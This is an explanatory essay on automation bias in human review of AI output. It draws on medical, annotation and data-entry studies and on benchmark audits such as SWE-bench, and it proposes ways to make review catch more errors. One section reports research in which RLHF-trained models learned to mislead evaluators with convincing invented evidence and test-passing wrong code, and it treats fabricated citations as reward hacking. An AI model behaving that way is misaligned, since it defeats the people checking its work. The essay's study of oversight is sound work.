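Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity to cancers the AI had missed (the share of those cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for a shorter time.

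The eye movements suggest that inattention caused at least part of the problem. The readers could see the whole image in both conditions and could usually find these cancers without help, but they spent less time looking where the cancers were when the AI was present. A reviewer with access to a source page may likewise read it less carefully, or not open it, if no problem is highlighted.

The study was small and used a test set deliberately filled with AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Its advantage over the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is that the same readers also read the images without AI.

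### From planted errors to everyday work

Experiments like these measure how often people accept an error when shown one. The quality of the published data also depends on how common errors are. Sánchez notes that the 30% error rate in the second part of the mammography experiment is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

The acceptance rate could also be higher or lower outside the laboratory. Participants in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, so they may take less care than they would at work. But a system that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 gives people more chances to become suspicious than one that has been right for months. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The simulations are good evidence that competent people follow wrong advice and fairly good evidence about which people do so more often, but poor evidence about the rate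 in any particular workplace.

The largest trial that Sánchez describes, MASAI, found that AI support helped on balance. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase.

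That result is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and the lack of a prompt lowers readers' sensitivity to those cancers by 32 percentage points. This reduces overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. If the AI's prompts raise sensitivity to the other nine in ten by more than 3.6 points, readers with AI still find more cancers than readers alone. MASAI shows that AI support can improve results overall, but not that the radiologists were free of automation bias.

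*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against automation bias in routine work. It reports a randomised trial in China with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. Before their appointment, two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote the specialist a report that included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers then checked whether the specialists' own notes differed when they had received a report.

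A statistical classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and separate comparisons of history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment showed no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the chatbot's text was not adopted directly.

The comparison between whole groups of notes is good evidence that the specialists weren't pasting chatbot reports into their notes in bulk. It is weaker evidence on whether they would have caught an error, partly because the researchers planted none. If the chatbot mostly suggested what the specialists would have written anyway, copying every diagnosis would have barely changed the comparison. In a sample of cases with chatbot reports, 66.7% of the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes. The notes disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases and were blank in the rest. There were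 therefore few cases in which deferring to the chatbot would have led to a different note than independent judgement.

The setting probably also protected the specialists. They spent about 15 seconds on the report and then talked to the patient for around three minutes, so they always went back to the source. The directory's reviewer can approve a diff without opening the page. If that difference explains the result, it is a reason to make checking the source a standard part of review. The specialists still benefited from the reports. Their consultations were 28.7% shorter than those without the chatbot, and 63 of the 72 specialists who found it useful for decisions named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

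People can also underuse good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model scored 92% alone. By the reasoning in the worked example, physicians who copied the model's answers would have done much better.

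That could be algorithm aversion, but the trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, stuck to their first impressions or asked the model poor questions. Taken with the trial in Pakistan, the result suggests that doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad, and can follow too much bad advice and too little good advice. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would only address their use of bad advice.

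### When expertise helps

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in every study that compared groups, but by very different amounts. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. In the simulation with residents, the advanced group's choice of next step barely changed. In the aneurysm study, the very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable both with and without the AI's false findings.

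The formula from the worked example suggests why expertise should help. Experts defer to the AI less, partly because they have less reason to. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the reviewer 99%, the AI is right in only a third of the cases where exactly one of them is right, so the reviewer has good reason to overrule it.

Expertise helps reviewers catch only the errors that conflict with what they know. Someone who has worked with grants for ten years will know that a small fund is unlikely to raise its maximum award from $20,000 to $250,000, but won't know whether a bookkeeping course costs $1,450 or $1,540. To check the price, they need to look at the page, just as a newcomer would.

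Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise, and there is less evidence that it helps. The doctors in Pakistan had all taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still misled them. Sánchez points out that the trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. A reviewer who knows that language models make mistakes still has to work out which diffs contain them.

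Expertise may also fade when people rely on AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, which compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Suppose the unaided accuracy of the directory's reviewer similarly dropped from 90% to 80%. In cases where only the reviewer or only the AI was right, it would be the AI 92% of the time, up from 84%, so the drop in the reviewer's accuracy would make deferring to the AI more reasonable.

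### When explanations help

Showing people the AI's reasons can reduce over-reliance, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Liu and colleagues also report that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently prevent this.

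To explain the $250,000 award, the model could write, "The fund has expanded its giving, and the maximum award now reflects its larger budget." That sounds plausible, and the reviewer would have to investigate the fund to find out that it is wrong. If the screen instead showed the sentence from the snapshot, "Last year we gave $250,000 in total", the reviewer could see within seconds that the figure is the fund's total giving, not its maximum award.

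The first explanation is also an unreliable account of what the model did. Sánchez notes that explanations produced after a prediction are approximations, that small changes to the input can alter them, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sánchez offers a similar interpretation of why AI has helped more with screening than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a spot that an AI marks on a scan by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. No trial has tested this interpretation directly. If it is right, human review is well suited to deadlines and fees, which a reviewer can usually check by reading one sentence, but not to a field such as "suitable for beginners", which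 requires reading most of the course description and forming an opinion.

A quotation can be accurate but come from the wrong course or year, so it helps reviewers most when the screen also shows the heading and surrounding lines.

### When accountability helps

Bengio and colleagues write that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with several factors, including accountability, and that researchers have proposed greater accountability as one remedy for automated systems other than AI. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch also thinks that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce the bias. Neither his experiment nor the others described above tested this. The accuracy bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment was a weak form of the same idea, and it made no meaningful difference.

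Accountability could also backfire, depending on what people have to answer for. If the directory's manager asks the reviewer to justify every rejection but never an acceptance, accepting becomes the safe choice, and the reviewer has another reason to side with the AI. Sánchez cites a recommendation that avoids this imbalance by asking doctors to justify either accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation, and to record a reason other than the fact that the system produced it. For the small-grants fund, "the page gives $20,000 as the maximum" would be an adequate reason, while "the model is usually right" would not, even though it is true.

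A rule like this takes time to follow. Van Zyl reports that, according to reviews published in 2025, automation bias is more common when people make decisions under time pressure. In the first cycle of January, when 160 diffs arrive instead of 40, the reviewer may be unable to open all 160 pages, even if they know they will have to answer for every mistake. They will probably side with the AI on the pages they don't open.

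## What happens when reviewed AI data is used for training and evaluation

A wrong deadline that the reviewer misses harms the people who look up that fund. It can do more harm if the operator reuses the directory's approved records as training examples for a new extraction model or as an answer key for testing one. Each record already pairs a snapshot with values that a person has accepted, so reusing the records for either purpose takes little extra work.

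### Errors with a pattern

Suppose the operator has 10,000 approved award records, and 200 (2%) of them are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, about 98% of the examples for every kind of page are correct, and a model trained on them should mostly learn to read pages correctly.

Now suppose that all 200 errors come from the 300 pages that mention both a maximum award and a yearly total, because reviewers kept accepting the total. Two-thirds of the examples for these pages are then wrong. A model that learns the most common pattern would take the yearly total on all 300 pages, so its error rate would be 3%, higher than that of its training data.

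The same errors distort test results. If an answer key of 1,000 records has the same mix, 30 pages mention both sums and the key is wrong on 20 of them.

| Model | Real accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the yearly total on all 30 pages | 97% | 99% |
| Reads every page correctly | 100% | 98% |

The worse model gets the better score, and an operator who trusted the test would deploy it.

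This is a simplified picture, because a large model may already have learned that a yearly total isn't a maximum award, and a few hundred bad examples might not change that. But there is some direct evidence that accepted errors matter. *ContextRL* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, built training sets of 50,000 examples in which between 0% and 30% were wrong answers that had passed as correct. It concluded that removing these examples is important for the model's performance. The experiment varied the number of errors but not whether they had a pattern.

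The errors that remain after human review tend to follow a pattern, because people catch some types much more often than others. Suppose a model swaps digits in 100 values and misapplies a rule in another 100, and reviewers catch 80% of the digit errors but only 30% of the rule errors. That would leave 20 digit errors and 70 rule errors, raising the share of rule errors from half to about four-fifths. The data would have fewer errors after review, but they would form a clearer pattern for the next model to learn.

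### Why agreement between reviewers can mislead

A common way to check labels is to give the same items to two people and count how often they agree. This is fairly reliable if they work separately, since two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely make the same one. It is much less reliable if both have seen the same AI suggestion.

Suppose two people each get 95% of 1,000 values right. In the first row below, they extract the values themselves. In the other two rows, they review proposals from an AI that is wrong on 100 values, and each catches 50 of those errors and accepts everything else.

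| How they work | Agreement | Wrong values they agree on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separately, with independent errors | About 90% | 3 at most |
| Same AI proposals, catching errors independently | 95% | 25 |
| Same AI proposals, catching the same 50 errors | 100% | 50 |

Each person is 95% accurate in every row, but agreement rises from 90% to 100%. If a third person settles every disagreement correctly, almost no errors remain for the first pair, but all 50 remain for the last pair because those two people never disagree. Errors that several checkers tend to make on the same items, like these 50, are called correlated errors.

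The last row is extreme, but real reviewers probably fall between the second and third rows, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others too. Beck and colleagues similarly note that earlier studies reporting high quality from AI-suggested labels often measured it by agreement, which may overstate quality when the annotators saw the same suggestions.

### An early experiment with suggested labels

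Researchers noticed this well before LLMs. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) describes an experiment in which two people labelled each word in a set of English sentences as a noun, adjective, verb and so on. They first labelled 50 sentences by hand, and later labelled the same sentences by correcting software's suggestions. For half of the sentences, the suggestions came from a tagger that was 96.4% accurate, and for the rest, from one that was 81.6% accurate.

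| Sentences | More accurate annotator | Less accurate annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 25, by hand | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| First 25, correcting the good tagger | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Other 25, by hand | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| Other 25, correcting the poor tagger | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The taggers' suggestions helped the weaker annotator, especially when they were good. The stronger annotator was no more accurate with the good tagger and less accurate with the poor one, making mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both worked much faster with the good tagger. The stronger annotator's time per ten sentences fell from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5.

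The stronger annotator also made more systematic errors with the good tagger than when working by hand. A typical error was labelling a past participle as an adjective, which the tagger also tended to do.

Agreement between the two annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.947 when they labelled by hand and 0.983 with the good tagger. Part of the increase came from the weaker annotator becoming more accurate. But with the good tagger, the two annotators still mislabelled 1.8% and 2.9% of the words. If they had never mislabelled the same word, they would have disagreed on 4.7% of the words, but they disagreed on at most 1.7%. They must therefore have shared most of the stronger annotator's errors.

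The tagger did not cause all of these errors. The same calculation shows some shared errors in the sentences labelled by hand, and Fort and Sagot found mistakes in the answer key. The experiment had two annotators and 25 sentences per tagger, so it is better evidence that suggestions can make errors systematic than of how often they do.

### LLM suggestions and inflated scores

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with LLMs, using 410 online workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted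 on the form.

Without help, the majority chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. With the suggestions on screen, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. The share chosen by all five people rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A project manager who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the highlighted form produced far better data.

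Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missing ones.

| Answer key | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People working without suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People who had seen that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both rows. Only the key had changed, and it had moved towards whichever model was being tested.

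The task has no undisputed right answers, so 0.47 can't be taken as GPT-4's true score. People working alone often disagreed, and some may have overlooked a suitable label that a suggestion would have reminded them of. But 0.79 isn't independent evidence that the model is good, because the people who wrote the answer key could see the model's answers.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. When people worked alone, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal reason for a vaccine decision, with 4 excerpts. When they saw GPT-4's list, it had 19. A health department could have planned a campaign around a motive that appeared in the data mostly because GPT-4 had suggested it.

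The workers don't seem to have been careless. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, and they were no faster with them, though they spent part of that time answering an extra question about the suggestions' quality. They also felt more confident when they had suggestions. Specialists might resist the suggestions better, but Schroeder and colleagues didn't test any. In the invented directory, I expect the effect to be strongest for fields that call for an opinion, such as "suitable for beginners".

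*Pre-annotation Matters* (Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff) compared three tools for suggesting grammatical labels in an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adjusted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed, but still produced good annotations. That is reassuring if bad suggestions are easy to recognize, but a convincing error would get less effort than it needs.

### When approval is the training signal

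In the cases above, a model learns from approved data. Developers can also train a model on approval, by rewarding it when a person likes its output. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings.

The directory's operator could do something similar by rewarding the extraction model for each proposal the reviewer accepts. If the model is right on a share q of its proposals, and the reviewer has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, then

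acceptance rate = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d)

If a model is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer rejects 60% of its wrong proposals and 10% of its correct ones, the acceptance rate is 80%. If the model's accuracy improves to 90%, acceptance rises to 85%. Acceptance also rises to 85% if accuracy stays at 80% but the model's errors become harder to spot, so that the reviewer catches only 35% of them. When acceptance is the reward, both changes earn the same amount, and training will favour whichever is easier to make.

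*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people even when nobody intends it. The researchers trained two small models and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people approved wrong ones.

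| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the tasks. The evaluators were still trying. In the programming task, the student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Its wrong answers to questions had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

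The experimental conditions favoured this result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, several times what most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests. They showed that it matched human judgements fairly well, but a model can still earn it with a program that fails every other test.

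Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the experiment more directly in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. In one question-answering setup, for example, they say the reward model was given the question and the two possible answers but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't check an answer against the text and has to score it mostly on how convincing the argument sounds. When they fixed the problems in one setup and reran it, they found no support for the original claims.

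Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, so their result doesn't rule out the effect in the other two. But it is a good reason not to treat the table's figures as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They also say they are not questioning the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports that general claim. It measured four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds became more common in a test about selling products. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but the paper didn't measure whether people became worse at catching errors, which was Wen and colleagues' main claim.

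Fabricated citations are a simple example of the incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking distinguishes an answer that is sourced from one that merely looks sourced, and that feedback pipelines skip this expensive step. If the directory's operator wanted to train on the reviewer's decisions, it would be much safer to use only those where the reviewer had opened the source page.

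### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a useful comparison because people wrote the original data, so AI suggestions can't explain what its reviewers missed. AI companies have widely used its 500 programming problems to measure their models. Each problem comes from a real fault reported in open-source software. The model gets the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

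The original SWE-bench had many unfair problems, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good solutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers therefore screened 1,699 of the problems. Three of the developers reviewed each problem separately, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3% of the screened problems, and OpenAI took the final 500 from the rest.

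OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every objection. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked these 138 problems after its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and a problem whose tests reject correct solutions is very likely to be among them. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, were flawed. That figure is easier to reconcile with an earlier review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which called the error rate relatively low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

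The validators could have caught most of these flaws in 2024. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a good solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate faults but the description mentions only one. Both mismatches could be found by comparing the description with the tests, but to notice the first, a validator had to imagine a correct solution different from the original programmer's, which is hard in the same way as spotting a missing row in a diff.

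Even so, the validators may have done rather well. They removed about 1,160 problems and missed at least 82 flawed ones. If every removal was justified, they caught up to 93% of the flawed problems. About one in six of the published problems was still flawed because so many were flawed to begin with.

Other weaknesses come from how the models were trained, not from the validation. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so the models had seen those problems in training. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its ID. The validators judged whether each problem was fair, and however careful they were, they could not have known what future models would train on. OpenAI warned of the risk in 2024, saying that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material.

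The flaws also mattered more as models improved. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems in 2024, so the 82 flawed ones made up at most a quarter of its failures. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, which left little room for a better model to score higher. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one of these, it recalled from the software's release notes a detail that the tests required but the problem description left out. An operator who knew only the scores could have mistaken this recall for skill.

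OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own opinion before they saw the AI system's analysis, which should have made them less likely to all follow the same suggestion. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 for the AI-assisted review. But they reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had selected, so they could not catch any flaws it missed in the other 445.

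## Ways to make review catch more

The SWE-bench Pro engineers formed their own opinions first, but that did not help catch flaws in tasks they never saw. Most ways of improving review are just as narrow, so an operator needs to know which failure each one addresses.

| Failure | Measure | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer goes along with the AI's value | The reviewer records a value before seeing it | Slower review |
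| The reviewer can't easily compare the value with its source | A quotation and its location beside the value | False reassurance if the quotation doesn't support the value |
| Simple errors use up the reviewer's time | Automated checks before review | False alarms |
| The system misses a change | A random sample of records with no diff | A few minutes per record |
| Nobody knows how many errors get through | Seeded errors | Time spent writing and reviewing them |
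| The reviewer has a blind spot | A second reviewer who works independently | Up to twice the hours |

### Recording a value before seeing the AI's

People who copy data from paper forms into a computer have long used double entry to catch mistakes. Someone types the same form a second time, and software highlights any entries that don't match. An alternative is visual checking, in which a person compares the screen with the form.

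Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to use double entry, visual checking or no checking while typing in 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no checking. Errors in the visually checked data made coefficient alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, wrong for 66% of the students, sometimes by more than 0.40.

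Those students were checking their own typing. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) tested a situation closer to the directory's in their poster *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, by planting errors in data somebody else had typed. Of 680 entries, an average of 12.4 were still wrong after visual checking and 0.5 after double entry. These were interim results from 38 students, and the poster's abstract gives a smaller ratio between the two methods than its results section. But Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) also found double entry substantially more accurate in a later experiment with 412 students, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*.

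This is probably because visual checking relies on a person to notice each difference, while double entry leaves the comparison to software. Approving a diff with the source page open is a form of visual checking. To use double entry instead, the directory could show the reviewer the small-grants fund's page beside an empty box labelled "maximum award". The reviewer would type $20,000, and the software would flag the mismatch with the model's proposed $250,000.

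Someone then has to settle the mismatch. Barchard and colleagues suggest having people focus on matching the entries to the original sheet rather than to each other, perhaps by giving the mismatches to a new person. If there is only one reviewer, the directory could show the two figures in random order, without saying which came from the AI, and ask the reviewer for the sentence that supports the right one.

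Double entry would add about 17 hours a year if typing added a minute to each of the directory's 40 diffs per cycle. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how people use the data. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced errors in four trials of a drug for intestinal worms, but made little difference to the trials' conclusions. Scattered errors tend to matter less in an average over many patients than in the directory, where one wrong deadline can make somebody miss out on a grant.

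Comparing the reviewer's entries with the model's works best for dates, amounts and yes-or-no fields, where software can tell whether two entries match. It will not reveal an error that the reviewer and the model share, such as reading "maximum award" as the yearly total.

Some evidence suggests that a similar approach works when people make decisions with AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own decision first. They reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did. This result covers forcing functions as a group, so it is weaker evidence for deciding first in particular.

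The same study found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. An operator who chooses a review screen by asking reviewers which one they like could therefore pick the worse one. The forcing functions also helped some people much more than others, mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called "need for cognition"). A reviewer who dislikes such effort may type the first plausible figure on the page to get past the empty box.

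### Showing the source of each value

Quotations take much less of the reviewer's time than double entry. *EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for extracting data from medical studies that pairs each AI-extracted value with a verbatim quotation and its page in the original PDF. Reviewers who change a value attach their own quotation. The platform keeps the AI's value, each reviewer's entry and the final decision, so anyone can later trace how a published figure was reached.

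A quotation justifies a value only if it is genuine and supports the value. Software can check whether it is genuine. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments that extracts facts from published papers. Its software finds each quoted passage in the paper and stores the paper's own text and position instead of the model's version, because the model sometimes paraphrased a passage, stitched fragments together or cited the wrong part of the paper. A directory can check quotations against its snapshots in the same way.

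Checking whether a genuine quotation supports the value takes judgement. Two of the researchers checked 268 facts that the model had marked as supported.

| Verdict | First version, 268 facts | Revised version, 59 facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with a sound citation | 186 (69%) | 56 (95%) |
| Correct, with a faulty citation | 27 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
| Wrong field, too vague or unsupported | 55 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

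The revised version used instructions rewritten after the first review. These required the model to give a short exact quotation for every fact and to mark any fact without one as ambiguous. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the first review started with facts that software had flagged, whereas the second used a random sample.

The two remaining errors were values stored in the wrong field. In one, the model recorded the strain applied to a sample as the sample's form. The words were in the paper, so a search for the quotation would have found them, just as it would find the directory's $1,800 fee from the wrong course.

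Part of the revision addresses this problem by requiring the model to name the subject of each fact, such as the material it describes, separately from the value. If the directory did the same, the reviewer would see "$1,800, Advanced Bookkeeping" proposed for a record called "Introductory Bookkeeping" and could spot the mismatch without studying the page.

Kosuri and colleagues show how common this kind of error can be. They examined 1,003 disagreements between AI-extracted values and reference data, in a sample chosen to contain many errors. About two-thirds came from the reference data, differing conventions or the scoring, not from the model. Of the model errors, 160 came from the wrong context, such as the wrong treatment group or time point, and 138 were omissions, where the model left out a row or wrongly marked a value as not reported.

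Quotations do little to help reviewers catch omissions, because a blank field has nothing to quote. If a programme's record has no deadline, the reviewer has to search the page to find out whether there is one. Requiring this search makes sense for the few fields where a blank would mislead people.

Better field definitions can prevent some errors before they reach the reviewer. On one form, removing the hints, rules and examples from the field definitions cut Claude's accuracy score from 0.724 to 0.247 (on a scale from 0 to 1). That form was an extreme case, and on the others they improved the score by only 0.023 on average. But the directory's "maximum award" is the kind of field that needs a rule, such as "the most that one applicant can receive, not the fund's total spending". Writing that rule once takes less effort than catching the same mistake every few weeks. Reviewers may also miss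 the mistake, since people in the emissions experiment caught only 31% of such errors even with the rules on their screens.

### Automated checks and attention by risk

Software can test every proposal with negligible effort and without the fatigue that reviewers feel by the end of a queue. *Checking for quality*, an online guide, lists the standard tests, such as whether a required field is empty, a value has the right type, a number falls within a permitted range and related fields agree with each other. Tests like these would catch several of the mistakes described in earlier sections.

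| Check | Mistake in the directory |
| --- | --- |
| The decision date comes after the deadline | The deadline moved but the model missed the new decision date |
| A new award is at most three times the old one | Last year's total spending listed as the maximum award |
| The registration number matches the record | An award from the wrong Northfield Foundation |
| No programme is both open and past its deadline | A closed round that still looks open |

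The perovskite database goes furthest with this approach. Shabih and colleagues force the model to use only permitted fields and data types, convert all quantities to standard units, and remove any solar cell that exceeds the theoretical limit on efficiency. They can safely delete such a value because no real device could have produced it. The directory's rules are weaker, since a small fund occasionally receives a large donation and raises its award tenfold. A proposal that fails a check there should go to the reviewer with a note of the reason instead of being deleted.

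Comparing two sources is a stronger test than checking a value against a rule, as the Portuguese grant system showed with its forms and invoices. If a funder's page and its application form give different deadlines, at least one is wrong, even if both dates look normal.

The reviewer can then concentrate on the proposals that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm. Suppose, as before, that the directory produces 1,000 diffs a year and 100 are wrong. Opening the page and checking a diff properly takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors. The figures below are invented, but a real operator could measure them after a few months of careful review.

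| Group | Diffs | Wrong | Hours to check all | Errors caught per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed an automated check | 150 | 50 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Other deadlines, amounts and opening dates | 350 | 30 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 500 | 20 | 25 | 0.7 |

Checking the first two groups takes 25 hours and catches 72 errors. Another 25 hours on the last group would catch only 18, most of them less harmful, such as an outdated course description. The reviewer could skim the diffs in the last group and check a random tenth of them carefully.

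The random sample tests whether the third group is as safe as the operator thinks. If 2 of 50 are wrong, the best estimate of the group's error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 13%. That is too imprecise to publish, but finding 15 wrong would show that the operator had misjudged the group. The review screen should hide which diffs failed a check and which came from the sample until the reviewer has decided. Otherwise the reviewer may check the sampled ones less carefully, as breast-screening readers did when the AI gave no prompt.

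A sample of diffs can't reveal missed changes, so the operator also needs to sample records that have no diff. Each cycle, the reviewer could open 20 of these at random, type in the deadline, award and status from the live page, and let software compare them with the public record. This covers 520 records a year. If 5 of them had missed changes, the operator could estimate that about 1% of records without a diff have a missed change at a typical moment (95% interval 0.4% to 2.2%), or roughly 10 in the whole directory. Some other mismatches will come from edits to the live page since the last fetch. The operator can tell the two apart by checking the stored snapshot. If it already shows the new value, the system missed the change.

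### Seeding errors to estimate what reviewers miss

Careful sampling measures the quality of the data, but only if somebody checks the sample almost perfectly. To measure the reviewer, an operator can seed the queue with known errors and count how many the reviewer flags. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the operator plants 20 errors over a few months and the reviewer flags 12 of them. The estimated detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. If the reviewer also flagged 30 real errors in that time, those 30 should be about 60% of the real errors in the queue. The queue then held about 50 real errors (30/0.6), and the reviewer missed about 20 of them.

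With so few planted errors, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 8 to 48. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to 50–69% and the range of missed errors to about 13–30. In a directory with 40 diffs per cycle, planting 100 errors without filling the queue with them would take a long time, so a small operator may have to accept the rough estimate.

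The calculation also works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Swapped digits are the easiest errors to plant because software can do it automatically, but people also catch them most often. Suppose the operator plants 20 swapped digits and the reviewer catches 16 (80%), while the real errors are an even mix of swapped digits, wrong cells and broken rules. At the rates from the emissions experiment, the reviewer would catch only 63% of the real errors. If the reviewer caught 30 real errors, the operator would estimate that 7 or 8 had been missed, when the actual number would be about 18.

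One solution is to model the planted mistakes on real ones. Mistakes that readers reported, or that turned up in a careful sample, are better models than those the reviewer has already caught, which are biased toward the kinds reviewers can catch. The operator can then estimate a separate detection rate for each type of mistake.

Planted errors must also be detectable. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research papers to test AI reviewers. Each edit left the contradicting evidence in place, so an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results section still gave 2.25. A review confirmed that a reader could find each error. If the directory's operator plants a wrong fee in a proposal, the snapshot should still show the correct one.

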